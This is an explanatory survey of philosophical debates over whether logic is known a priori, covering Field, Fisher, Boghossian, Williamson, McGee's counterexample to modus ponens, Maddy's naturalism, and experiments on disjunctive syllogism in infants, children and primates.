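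Default reasonableness is easy to claim, however. An astrologer could say that it is reasonable by default to infer people's characters from their birthdays. We could answer that modus ponens leads from truths to truths and astrology doesn't, but that gives a reason for preferring modus ponens, and a rule that is reasonable by default was supposed to need none. Field's answer is the nonfactualism named in the title of *Epistemological Nonfactualism and the a Prioricity of Logic* (1998). According to Janvid, he holds that no factual property makes these rules reasonable. On this view, to call a rule reasonable is to evaluate it, and people who evaluate rules differently haven't overlooked a fact. Field can still reject astrology by rating it badly, but his view will disappoint anyone who hoped to learn how reason gives us knowledge of logic.

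### Fisher's modest empiricism

*Revising Logic* answers Field by distinguishing two kinds of reason for revising a rule. Fisher calls a reason *strongly* empirical if evidence counts against the rule according to our best methods of weighing evidence. A reason is *modestly* empirical if the evidence leaves several revisions open and we choose one on practical grounds such as simplicity. She thinks there are no strongly empirical reasons for revising logic, but that there could be modestly empirical ones. She doesn't think Neurath's ship helps the empiricist against Field, because whichever rule we test, we treat the others as beyond question while we derive the prediction.

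Her example is Putnam's proposal, although she doesn't endorse quantum logic. To compare the options, she uses Gilbert Harman's rule for changing one's mind. The rule counts the new beliefs you would acquire and the old ones you would give up, including only those you hold explicitly, and favors the change with the smallest total. On Putnam's account, someone who accepts hidden variables has to add strange laws about how measurements disturb particles, and further beliefs to explain those laws. Someone who accepts the Copenhagen interpretation needs new beliefs to explain why cats and tables don't behave as electrons do. A quantum logician gives up one direction of the distributive law. If that is the smallest change, the quantum logician has a reason to make it, even though no observation has counted against the law.

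The count is less favourable than this suggests, because it leaves out the mathematics that a quantum logician would have to recheck. But Fisher needs only the general point, which she takes from Quine's comparison of logic with astronomy and physics. When physicists choose between two interpretations that fit the same results, they also go beyond the evidence, and we still call their work empirical science. She argues that we should therefore call a choice to revise logic empirical if it is made for the same kind of reason. An apriorist can reply that neither choice is purely empirical. The two sides would then disagree mainly about the word "empirical", and the revision thesis, which requires empirical grounds *alone*, would need rewording to fit Fisher's view.

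Modest reasons also seem to have limits. Anyone who follows Harman's rule has to reason that if a revision has the smallest total, she should prefer it, that this one does, and that she should therefore prefer it. She could choose to drop the distributive law this way, but choosing to drop modus ponens would require using it. Fisher faces a related problem with the practical principles, because an empiricist who treated simplicity as unrevisable would only have moved the a priori from logic to method. Fisher agrees that Katz's paradox would be fatal if there were facts about which revisions are justified, and she avoids it by denying that there are any. Resnik and Orlandi are inclined to say the same about norms in general. On their view, people who have sincerely changed their standards can judge the change only by the standards they now have.

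Fisher defends empiricism with much the same account of justification that Field combines with the a priori. If that account is right, someone who gave up modus ponens for the sake of simplicity would not be ignoring any fact about what is justified.

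## Modus ponens: whether understanding "if" is enough to justify it

Field and Fisher both deny that there are facts about which rules are justified. Apriorists who think there are such facts have to say what those facts are. Modus ponens is a good test case, since everyone in the dispute uses it and nobody seems able to argue for it without using it.

Suppose a man wants to hear some music. He knows from the concert schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He looks at a calendar, finds that today is the 20th, concludes that she is playing and picks up the phone. This is Boghossian's example in Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, a pair of opposing papers from 2003. He asks what justifies the man in his conclusion. It isn't enough that he is justified in believing the premises and that the inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, as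 another inference shows:

- x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, and n is greater than 2.
- So xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ.

Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that this inference never fails. But a woman who drew the conclusion in 1950 without a proof would not have been justified. The man with the concert schedule seems to have something she lacked.

### Seeing that the conclusion follows

According to the philosopher Laurence BonJour, the man can see that his conclusion follows. In *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998), BonJour rejects both Quine's view and the view that a priori knowledge comes only from grasping meanings or concepts. When he thinks carefully about a simple inference, he writes, he is able "simply to see or grasp or apprehend" that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He calls this rational insight, and he thinks it shows us both that a claim must be true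 and why. He doesn't think it is infallible. In a profile of his own work, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, he allows that experience can count against something we have an a priori reason to believe, and can even override that reason. So he rejects the confirmation thesis, but his account doesn't rule out the revision thesis.

BonJour's main argument is that without a priori reasons, we would have no reason to believe anything about what we haven't observed. Suppose a woman finds fresh footprints in the snow and concludes that somebody walked there during the night. She sees the footprints but not the walker. BonJour thinks her conclusion is reasonable only if she has a good reason to accept that *if* there are footprints like these, somebody walked there. She can't see that this conditional is true. She could support it by recalling other people making footprints,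 but she would then need another conditional to get from those cases to this one. Sooner or later, BonJour argues, she must rely on a conditional that she has an a priori reason to accept.

Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, replies that the same argument would refute BonJour. We also believe many things that go beyond what we directly see by rational insight. If experience can't support the principles that take us beyond experience, then presumably insight can't support the principles that take us beyond insight. BonJour could answer that one insight supports a premise while another supports the principle of inference. But an empiricist can say the same about two experiences, unless experience can't support a principle at all. The usual reason given for thinking it can't is that we experience only particular things, whereas principles are general. BonJour then needs to explain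 how insight can reach beyond particular things.

His explanation is that when we think about triangles, triangularity is somehow part of the thought, though without making the thought triangular. Casullo thinks this explains at most how we can think about particular triangular things. Boghossian points out that someone who believes that the angles of a triangle add up to 320 degrees is also thinking about triangles, so the presence of triangularity in a thought can't explain why only the belief in 180 degrees is justified. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, had already complained that the word "intuition" only gives a name to what needs explaining. He thinks appeals to what we can conceive are no better. If we say that we can't conceive of a married bachelor, we have really reasoned that a bachelor is an unmarried man and so is unmarried, which already uses logic.

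These complaints don't show that we lack rational insight, since people could see long before anyone knew what a retina does. But Boghossian also argues, in the manner of Carroll's Tortoise, that insight would not help the man with the concert schedule even if he had it. Suppose he sees that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this to his own case he needs modus ponens, so he would have to be justified in using the rule before his insight could justify him in using it. If he sees only that this one inference is valid, he still has to get from "my inference is valid" to "I am justified in believing that Argerich is playing", and Boghossian thinks this takes modus ponens too.

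Wright says a defender of insight should answer that when the man sees that his conclusion follows from things he knows, this directly justifies the conclusion, just as seeing a blue sky directly justifies him in believing that the sky is blue. Wright doesn't endorse this answer. Boghossian thinks the man is making an inference, whether he notices it or not, like someone who looks at dark clouds and expects rain. The comparison isn't very convincing, because dark clouds can pass without rain, but a conclusion that follows from true premises can't be false. BonJour has the harder task of explaining what the insight contributes, because if the man can go straight from his insight to the conclusion without any reasoning, it is hard to see why he couldn't have gone straight from the premises.

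Martin adds that logicians arguing about a rule rarely appeal to insight and usually cite particular arguments that everyone accepts. Williamson, for example, objected to a three-valued logic of vagueness because it doesn't validate the step from "Jack is not a philosopher" to "Jack is not a bald philosopher" when Jack is borderline bald. Martin concludes that we have no direct access to the laws of logic. How logicians argue is weaker evidence against insight into single inferences. Logicians on both sides usually take it for granted that the inferences they cite are good, and how they know this still has to be explained.

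### A justification that uses the rule

Boghossian accepts that any argument for modus ponens has to use it. The usual argument relies on the truth table for "if", which lists the cases in which an "if" statement is true:

1. Suppose that P is true and that "if P then Q" is true.
2. By the truth table, if P is true and "if P then Q" is true, then Q is true.
3. So Q is true.

We get line 3 from the other two by modus ponens. Boghossian calls an argument like this rule-circular, because it uses the rule that it is meant to justify. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and such arguments are worthless because people could use them to prove anything. A rule-circular argument isn't guaranteed to succeed in this way, since for many rules there is no such argument. But there is one for some absurd rules, as the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto showed with a rule that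 lets us infer "all snow is white" from any statement whatever:

1. Suppose that P.
2. Then all snow is white, by the rule.
3. So if P, then all snow is white.

P could be any statement, so the rule seems never to lead from truth to falsehood.

Boghossian therefore holds that a rule-circular argument justifies a person in believing that a rule is valid only if she was already entitled to reason by that rule. She is entitled to do so if reasoning by it is part of what gives one of her words its meaning. He thinks that people mean what they do by "if" because of the inferences they make with it, above all modus ponens. Someone with no tendency to reason this way would have no thoughts containing "if", so she couldn't wonder whether modus ponens is valid, and it would make no sense to demand that she justify the rule before using it. Giaquinto's rule is different because we can understand "all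 snow is white" without it, and that understanding lets us tell that the rule is a bad one.

This is a form of epistemic analyticity, but Boghossian applies it first to the inference and then to beliefs about the inference. A child can think with "if" without having the concept of validity, so having the concept "if" can't require believing that modus ponens is valid. The child is entitled to reason by the rule, and an adult can then use the truth table to justify the belief that the rule is valid.

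Someone who seriously doubted modus ponens would reject this argument at line 3. Boghossian accepts that. He thinks we can have good reasons that would not persuade a determined sceptic, and that our reasons for believing in other people's minds are probably like this too. But an empiricist about logic, unlike the sceptic, agrees that modus ponens is valid and asks why the meaning of a word should entitle anyone to an inference.

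### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior made up a word to show that it doesn't always do so. His word, "tonk", joins two statements and has two rules:

- Adding: from "P", infer "P tonk Q".
- Removing: from "P tonk Q", infer "Q".

The adding rule resembles a rule for "or", and the removing rule resembles a rule for "and". Together they lead from any statement to any other. From "Paris is in France", the adding rule lets us infer "Paris is in France tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that the removing rule lets us infer "the moon is made of cheese". If people were entitled to every inference they built into the meaning of a word, anyone who introduced "tonk" would be entitled to believe whatever they liked.

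In 2001 Boghossian answered that "tonk" has no meaning. On his view, rules give a word a meaning only if there is some meaning on which they never lead from truth to falsehood. We can look for one by asking what each rule requires of "P tonk Q":

| P | Q | If the adding rule is safe | If the removing rule is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true or false |
| true | false | true | false |
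| false | true | true or false | true or false |
| false | false | true or false | false |

When P is true and Q is false, "P tonk Q" would have to be both true and false, so no truth table fits. A truth table can fit modus ponens, which requires only that "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false.

The American logician Nuel Belnap had proposed a different condition in 1962. Under this condition, a new word must not let us derive new conclusions that don't contain that word. "Tonk" violates this, but classical "not" can violate it too. If we start with only the two usual rules for "if" (modus ponens, and the rule that lets us assert "if P then Q" once we have derived Q from P), we can't prove "((P → Q) → P) → P". Once we add the classical rules for "not", we can, even though the formula doesn't contain "not". An intuitionist may conclude that something is wrong with classical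 "not", while a classical logician may conclude that the two rules for "if" were incomplete. So Belnap's condition excludes "tonk", but it can't settle a dispute between real logics unless we first decide which words to start with.

By 2003 Boghossian thought his own condition was too weak. He invented the word "flurg", with the rules that every elliptic equation is flurg and that every flurg equation corresponds to a modular form. Together these rules imply that every elliptic equation corresponds to a modular form, a deep result that Wiles proved part of on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. Since the result is true, the rules for "flurg" never lead from a truth to a falsehood, but nobody could be justified in believing the result just by making up a word.

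Boghossian thinks the trouble with "flurg" is that people can't use it unless they accept a theory about elliptic equations. Physicists introduced "neutrino" more cautiously. To use the word, they had to accept only that *if* anything fits the theory of neutrinos, then neutrinos do, so someone who thought there were no neutrinos could use the word to say so. Boghossian calls a concept defective if it could have left open whether anything fits its theory but doesn't. We can't be cautious about "if" in this way, because we would need the word "if" to express our caution. So a person who has "if" among her basic concepts can't avoid reasoning by modus ponens, and Boghossian concludes that nobody can blame her for it.

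This is ingenious, but it proves less than an apriorist needs. Boghossian says he is explaining only how an inference can be blameless, and he leaves open whether it must also be valid. We don't blame a prisoner for believing the only newspaper he can get, but that doesn't make the newspaper reliable. García-Arnaldos and Martínez-Vidal (2025), in *Inferentialism naturalized and anti-exceptionalism about logic*, report Wright's similar complaint that Boghossian hasn't explained how such "blind" reasoning gives us knowledge.

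### The 1980 election

Williamson attacks an earlier step, the claim that nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. His best example is McGee, who published his counterexample to the rule in 1985. Just before the American presidential election of 1980, the polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, whom McGee counts as the other Republican in the race, was a distant third. Someone who had read the polls had good reason to believe two things:

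1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, she should conclude:

3. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

But she had good reason to think that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would. Suppose she gave Reagan a 70 per cent chance, Carter 28 and Anderson 2. She should then be certain of line 1 and 72 per cent confident in line 2. Reagan loses in 30 cases out of 100, and Anderson wins only 2 of those, so her confidence in line 3 should be about 7 per cent. Normally, if one premise of a valid argument is certain, the conclusion is at least as probable as the other premise.

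Philosophers have tried to save modus ponens in several ways:

- *Reading "if" as in the textbooks.* In classical logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". Line 3 then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, and its probability is 72 per cent, as it should be. But "if Reagan doesn't win, a horse will" gets 70 per cent on this reading, and few people think that English works like that.
- *Separating truth from reasons to believe.* Martin attributes this reply to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues. A valid rule never leads from truth to falsehood, and McGee has shown only that people can have good reason to believe the premises without having good reason to believe the conclusion. Anyone who says this still has to explain why 7 per cent doesn't measure how likely line 3 is to be true.
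- *Rejecting line 1.* On Robert Stalnaker's theory, an "if" statement is true when its second half holds in the situation most like the actual one in which its first half holds. Reagan actually won, so the situation to consider for line 1 is the actual one. Line 3 is false there, because Carter was the runner-up, and so line 1 is false as well. Most people find this hard to accept.
- *Denying that the argument is an instance of modus ponens.* E. J. Lowe took this view. One way to defend it is to say that in line 1 we consider Reagan's losing on the supposition that a Republican wins, while in line 3 we consider it without that supposition.

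McGee's example is hard to dismiss because line 1 seems to mean the same as "if a Republican wins and it isn't Reagan, it will be Anderson", which is obviously true. Suppose that we can always merge two "if" clauses like this. Then modus ponens forces the textbook reading on us. Let D be the statement "not P, or Q":

1. D and P together imply Q, so "if D and P, then Q" is a truth of logic.
2. Separating the clauses again, "if D, then if P then Q" is also a truth of logic.
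3. So by modus ponens, D implies "if P then Q".

Modus ponens also gives us the reverse, since "if P then Q" can't be true when P is true and Q is false. "If P then Q" would then be true in exactly the same cases as "not P, or Q". Anyone who thinks the English "if" means more than this has to reject line 1, give up merging the clauses, or restrict modus ponens.

Williamson thinks it would be absurd to say that McGee doesn't understand the word "if", whether or not McGee chose correctly. McGee speaks English like everyone else and is an expert on conditionals. Williamson also imagines a man called Peter who denies the law "every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every" implies existence, as many readers of Aristotle have, and he believes a conspiracy theory on which there are no foxes. He is wrong about foxes, and perhaps about "every", but he can discuss both with other English speakers.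 If Peter and McGee understand these words, then a person can understand a logical word without accepting the laws and inferences that supposedly give it its meaning. The philosopher Paolo Casalegno described other cases in which someone understands a logical word but is unable to make the corresponding inference.

Boghossian (2012), in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic*, argues that neither Williamson nor Casalegno has a recipe for genuine counterexamples. McGee is probably the easiest case for Boghossian to answer. McGee rejects modus ponens only where the conclusion is another "if" statement, and he would still conclude that Argerich is playing. So the inferences that give "if" its meaning could be the simple ones. But Williamson can imagine another expert who rejects some of those, perhaps because of the paradoxes about baldness and other vague properties. If competent speakers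 can each reject a different part of the rule, there may be no inference that everyone has to accept in order to understand "if". Boghossian could still plausibly say that a person who rejected nearly all of them would no longer have the concept. But that would not explain why the man with the concert schedule is entitled to the one inference he makes.

McGee's example does not support the revision thesis, even though it involves opinion polls, because an invented election would have worked just as well.

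Boghossian has since moved away from his concept-based account. In *What is inference?* (2012), he wrote that a correct view of what people do when they infer threatens that account. García-Arnaldos and Martínez-Vidal note that by 2020, when he and Williamson published a book of their debates, he had adopted an account based on intuition. He had once seen no prospect of developing such an account.

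### Trust without evidence

Wright drew a different lesson from the failure to find a non-circular argument. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that people can be entitled to trust something without evidence for it. A chemist who reads a dial has to assume that her eyes are working. She can have them tested, but then she has to trust the optometrist's equipment and her own hearing. Roughly, Wright thinks we are entitled to trust what a project presupposes if we have no good reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Modus ponens seems to meet both conditions, since any argument for it would rely on modus ponens or on some other rule in the same position.

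Bad rules might meet these conditions too, which was also the problem with default reasonableness. Boghossian's example against that idea was someone who bases all her thinking on denying the law of noncontradiction. Wright can say that we have good reason to think she is wrong, but she doesn't accept the rules we would use to show it, so by her own standards she meets the conditions as well as we do. Wright's account explains why it can be rational to keep using modus ponens without an argument for it, but it gives us no reason to think the rule is valid.

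### Convention without stipulation

Jared Warren's *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) revives the view that logic is true by convention. For Warren, the convention is our practice of inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". He avoids Quine's regress because people do this without consulting a statement of the rule. Quine doubted that calling such a practice a convention explains anything, but Warren thinks it explains why modus ponens is valid in our language. On his view, because we use "if" this way, it means whatever it has to mean for the rule to be valid.

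An obvious objection to this view is Prior's "tonk", a connective whose rules let us infer anything from anything. Warren accepts that if a community really did reason by these rules, they would be valid in its language and every sentence of that language would be true. "The moon is made of cheese" would then be true in that language, but it would not mean what it means in ours. Boghossian doubts that such a community is possible, because people who were ready to infer anything from anything would not be inferring at all. Even if Warren is right about the community, his view has the drawback that we cannot say its members reason badly, only that they have chosen a useless language.

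### Why our convictions should be reliable

Suppose a man in Ohio always had true beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal. We would assume that something explained this, such as a telephone. If he convinced us that nothing could explain it even in principle, we would begin to doubt that he was right so often. Field used this example in 1989 to challenge people who believe in mathematical objects that have no effect on us, and the same challenge arises for logic. We think people's firmest convictions about what follows from what are nearly all true, and the apriorist should be able to say why. In a 2010 paper, Schechter separated two questions. One is how our capacity for deductive reasoning works so that it gives the right results. The other is how we came to have a capacity that works so well, which he answers by appeal to evolution.

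BonJour doesn't try to show that rational insight is reliable. An a priori argument would rely on insight, and an empirical one would seem to make our justification empirical. He replies that anyone who demands such an argument is refusing to take insight seriously as a source of reasons. Casullo observes that a follower of Quine could say the same about simplicity and coherence, which BonJour had criticised for lacking such an argument. Casullo recommends that rationalists look for empirical evidence for their view. This need not make the insights empirical. An optometrist can confirm that a woman's eyesight is good, but when she sees a bird, her seeing it justifies her belief that it is there.

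Accounts based on meaning do better with Field's challenge. If our inferences determine what "if" means, it is no coincidence that the basic ones are valid, because "if" would have meant something else had we reasoned differently. Warren can say this about any rules. Boghossian, who thinks some rules determine no meaning, still has to explain how we ended up with rules that do.

### Whether experience could still defeat the rule

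Most of these accounts would make modus ponens only weakly a priori. BonJour says that experience can override insight. Boghossian says that we shouldn't expect having a concept to give us more than a defeasible entitlement. His 2001 condition implies that a rule can't be invalid if it really gives a word its meaning, but evidence could still lead someone to doubt that modus ponens is such a rule. On Wright's account, someone loses the entitlement once they have good enough reason to think the rule fails. To show that modus ponens is immune to evidence, these philosophers would need a further argument, such as the one Boghossian and Wright later gave that nobody can build a coherent case against it.

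On Warren's view, our practice makes modus ponens valid in our language, so no observation could show that it is invalid there. Observations could at most give us a reason to switch to a different language, which is what Carnap thought.

An account based on meaning can therefore leave room for revision, and some philosophers have tried to combine one with anti-exceptionalism. García-Arnaldos and Martínez-Vidal examine a proposal by Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, who hold that logical words get their meanings from rules of inference but that these rules are natural, social facts. People create rough "proto-rules" by approving of some inferences and objecting to others, and logicians study, refine and apply them. García-Arnaldos and Martínez-Vidal think this avoids the adoption problem, because people already follow the basic rules when they argue and don't have to adopt them from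 a statement. They also think the proposal gives up part of what anti-exceptionalists wanted, since it treats some inferential practices as fundamental.

They are more worried about disagreement. If a community's approval makes its inferences correct, two communities can have conflicting rules, and Peregrin and Svoboda accept that there is no neutral standpoint for judging whose logic is right. Peregrin suggests that the communities should try to agree on a criterion for choosing. García-Arnaldos and Martínez-Vidal reply that they would need logic to reach that agreement. This is a smaller obstacle when the communities share enough rules to argue with. Intuitionists and classical logicians disagree about excluded middle, but both reason by modus ponens and can use it when they argue about the rules they don't share.

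## Disjunctive syllogism in infants and animals: logic as a fact about the world and the mind

Schechter appealed to evolution to explain why people reason so reliably. The American philosopher Penelope Maddy developed a detailed account of this kind, mainly in *Second Philosophy* (2007) and *The Logical Must* (2014). She thinks that a basic part of logic is true because of how the world is arranged, and that people reason by it because their minds are built to detect that arrangement.

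Suppose a blindfolded woman takes a coin from a jar that holds only dimes and one kind of foreign coin. She can feel that it isn't a dime, so she concludes that it is foreign. This is disjunctive syllogism. Maddy points out that the coins' metal and design don't affect the inference's reliability. It is enough that the coin has one of two properties and lacks one of them.

### A world of objects and properties

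Maddy says a part of the world has KF-structure, named after Kant and Frege, if it consists of objects that have properties and stand in relations, and if some facts there depend on others, as a puddle may depend on a leaking pipe. Some matters can be unsettled, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. An "or" statement about such a world is true if at least one of its parts is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unsettled.

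Rudimentary logic consists of the rules that never lead from truths to anything untrue in a world like this. Disjunctive syllogism is one of them. If "P or Q" is true, at least one part is true, and if "not P" is also true, that part must be Q. The distributive law and universal instantiation also belong to rudimentary logic, as does modus ponens, as long as "if P then Q" means that Q depends on P. Excluded middle does not, because "he is bald or he isn't" is unsettled for the man with thinning hair. Proof by contradiction doesn't either. If supposing P leads to a contradiction, P isn't true, but it might be unsettled, so we can't conclude "not P".

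To get classical logic, we have to pretend that every matter is settled and that "if P then Q" means only "not P, or Q". Maddy compares this to a physicist pretending that a surface has no friction, which makes the theory much easier to use and usually does no harm. On her account, some classical rules describe how most of the world works, and others come from a convenient simplification.

This is a form of empiricism, but it doesn't rest on Quine's holism. Maddy doubts that scientists treat the success of a theory as evidence for everything in it. Around 1900, atomic theory was already very useful in chemistry, but some leading scientists did not believe in atoms until Jean Perrin's experiments on tiny particles suspended in liquid. Maddy's evidence for rudimentary logic is more direct than Quine's. It is whatever evidence we have that coins exist and have some properties but lack others.

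Maddy's view also allows logic to fail somewhere. If an electron's spin is down along x, quantum logic counts both "up along x or up along z" and "not up along x" as true. The first is true because the lines representing its two states span the whole plane of spin states. But "up along z" isn't true, since a measurement along z gives "up" only half the time. So disjunctive syllogism fails for the quantum "or". Maddy thinks that very small things may not be objects with properties in the required sense, so that rudimentary logic doesn't apply to them, but she doesn't conclude that we should reason about electrons in quantum logic. Whether very small things lack this structure depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, because in the pilot-wave theory every particle always has a position.

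For the psychological half of her account, Maddy drew on research by Elizabeth Spelke and others showing that infants track solid objects within their first months. Disjunctive syllogism is a harder test, because an infant may notice that a cup is red and that a ball is behind it without being able to think that the ball is in one cup *or* the other.

### Four cups and two stickers

In the first test in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016), an experimenter hid a ball in one of two buckets behind a screen, then turned the empty one upside down to show that it held nothing. The 24 toddlers, all 23 months old, went to the other bucket on 78.5 per cent of trials. Apes, dogs, ravens and parrots have passed similar tests.

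A toddler who sees that the left bucket is empty doesn't need disjunctive syllogism to choose the right one. She may think that the ball might be in the left bucket and might be in the right one, rule out the left, and go to the right because the ball still *might* be there. Or she may just avoid empty buckets. In both cases, learning about one bucket doesn't change what she believes about the other.

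Mody and Carey therefore tested 96 older children with four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hid one sticker in each pair. Then an adult competitor chose a cup that turned out to be empty, and the child chose next. The empty cup's partner was now certain to hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair had an even chance. In the practice trials, the experimenter put one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair, so the children could see which cup was certain without ruling anything out. There were 24 children in each age group, and they chose the certain cup this often:

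| Age | Practice trials | Test trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

Someone who avoided the empty cup and chose at random among the other three would pick the one certain to hold a sticker 33 per cent of the time. The youngest children did about that well. They almost never chose the empty cup, but seeing it didn't help them choose among the others. The older groups all did better than chance, and Mody and Carey concluded that they were using disjunctive syllogism. Mody and Carey also considered whether these children merely thought the empty cup's partner was more likely to hold a sticker. But the children chose it about as often as they chose the certain cup in the practice trials, where they had seen the sticker go in.

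A possible simpler explanation is that the empty cup drew the children's attention to its pair, and they took the cup next to it. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2020), in *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?*, tested this by sometimes taking a sticker out of the first cup in full view. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. Children didn't do this reliably until they were five. The younger ones may have stayed with the pair they had been looking at. Or they may have understood "or" as allowing a sticker in both cups, in which case they could use disjunctive syllogism but had no reason to switch. This trial tests the step from "P" to "not Q", which isn't disjunctive syllogism, so failing it can't show that a child lacks the rule.

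The youngest children's failure is also hard to interpret because four cups and two stickers are a lot to remember, as Mody and Carey acknowledged. Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea (2024), in *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, repeated the task but told the children where the sticker was not, and even those aged two and a half succeeded.

### The doll and the umbrella

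In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (*Science*, 2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues tested infants who could hardly speak by showing them films of two objects with identical tops, such as a doll and an umbrella. A screen hid both objects, and a cup scooped one up from behind it so that only the top showed. Then the screen came down to reveal the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup. But half the time, the cup turned out to contain an umbrella.

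Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 24 infants aged 19 months looked at the impossible outcome for 10.5 seconds on average and at the possible one for 7.7 seconds. Another 24 infants, aged 12 months, averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

But the infants might have looked longer because they saw the same object twice in a row. To check this, the researchers made films in which the screen stayed up. The umbrella came out from behind it and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. Now the impossible outcome was the doll, which should have been in the cup. New groups of 24 infants looked longer at the doll than at the umbrella, for 6.2 seconds against 4.9 at 19 months and 6.1 against 4.2 at 12 months. When they could first work out what was in the cup, their pupils also widened more than those of infants who had seen the object go in. They shifted their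 gaze from the umbrella to the cup on 71 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent when they had nothing to work out. Thirty adults who watched similar films reacted in much the same way.

This is good evidence that the infants worked out what was in the cup, but weaker evidence of how they did it. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues acknowledge that infants may use a sophisticated way of tracking objects rather than anything resembling sentences.

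### One guess at a time

In 2020 Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed that young children and animals think about only one possibility at a time. On this reading, the infant may guess that the umbrella is in the cup and treat her guess as a fact. When she sees the umbrella somewhere else, she changes her guess to the doll. If she guessed the doll first, she keeps that guess. Either way, she expects the doll without having thought "the doll or the umbrella".

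Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues had discussed a similar explanation, in which infants try the most likely possibility first and move to the next if it fails. They replied that the infants would have to represent all the alternatives, rank them and work through them, so this explanation assumes more than a logical inference does. This reply is weaker against Leahy and Carey's version, in which the infant only has to remember that there were two objects and that her guess was wrong.

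*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* offers a different reply, based on an experiment in which infants learned which of two toys a person preferred. Sometimes they had to work out which toy she was reaching for by eliminating the other. Suppose an infant guesses at random and, if she turns out to be wrong, guesses at random again. She will end up with the right toy three times out of four:

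½ + (½ × ½) = ¾.

In earlier research, infants did not attribute a preference to a person who chose the other toy a quarter of the time. Here they did attribute a preference, so they can't have been guessing in this way. But the calculation assumes that an infant may repeat a guess she has just seen was wrong. If the infant instead switches to the only other toy she remembers, she will always be right.

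The four-cup task separates the two explanations better. A child who makes one guess at a time guesses a cup in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, she moves her guess to its partner if it wasn't there already. She then treats both guesses as facts, so she should choose the partner half the time. In Mody and Carey's experiment, the youngest children chose it 36 per cent of the time, which looks more like choosing at random among the three remaining cups (33 per cent). The three-year-olds' 58 per cent is well above 33, but with 24 children it is too close to 50 to rule out single guesses. Only the five-year-olds' 76 per cent is well above 50.

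*Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) adds evidence from language. Most four-year-olds correctly say that possible events can happen and impossible ones can't, but they also say that merely possible events *have to* happen. We would expect this from a child who imagines one way things could go and checks only that nothing prevents it. Children under four are also bad at preparing for two outcomes. If someone drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, a two-year-old usually holds her hand under just one opening.

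Other recent experiments suggest that children grasp "or" early. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* describes a game in which 73 three-year-olds helped an experimenter get a particular gumball. They had to work out by elimination which of two machines *must* deliver it and which only *might*, and they reliably chose the right one. A child who treats her guesses as facts should see little difference between the machines, so the result is a serious problem for the single-guess reading at age three, though not at twelve months.

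Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, recorded where 36 toddlers, aged between about two and three and a half, looked before they chose between two things. In one task they saw a ball and an unfamiliar object and heard "Point at the dax!" Toddlers who were already looking at the unfamiliar object could have pointed straight away, but they often glanced at the ball and back first, as if to rule it out. They did the same when they heard that the winner of a race was *not* the lion, or had to find out which animal liked an activity they hadn't heard about before. Across the three tasks, toddlers who were looking at the right answer glanced away and back on 57 per cent of the trials that required elimination, compared with 23 per cent of those that didn't. They also pointed quickly after the glance.

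Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, suggested that children might learn a word like "dax" by assuming that each object has only one name. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda answer that this assumption rules out the ball but doesn't show that "dax" names the other object, since it might name neither. The toddler must also think that it names one of the two. They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow without this premise, but the toddler could supply the missing step by guessing. A child who drops one guess and treats the next as a fact would also look back and point without hesitation.

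*Thinking about possibilities* sets out two ways to reconcile the infants' success with the older children's failures. Young children may understand that there are two possibilities but be bad at planning for both. Or infants may be sensitive to both without being able to think about them explicitly. It isn't clear which explanation is right, and the second would give Maddy's view less support than she wants if detecting the structure of the world means more than reacting to it.

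### Baboons, chimpanzees and an orangutan

If some animals use disjunctive syllogism, it can't depend on language. In *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021) gave nine zoo baboons a version of the four-cup task in which the animals made both choices. Four passed the preliminary tests. When the first cup they chose was empty, these four as a group chose the other cup in that pair more often than chance, and three did so individually. When the first cup contained food, the same three were no better than chance at switching to the other pair. Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw note in *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?* that they found the same pattern in children younger than five.

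In a 2023 study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees chose among four cups arranged in two pairs. When they saw that one cup was empty, they switched to the other pair on 52 per cent of trials, although they should have stayed. When they saw food taken from a cup, they correctly switched on 85 per cent. An animal choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch 67 per cent of the time, because two of them are in the other pair. The chimpanzees therefore adjusted in the right direction in both cases, by about the same amount. Engelmann and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees judge how likely each cup is to contain food but have no concept of certainty.

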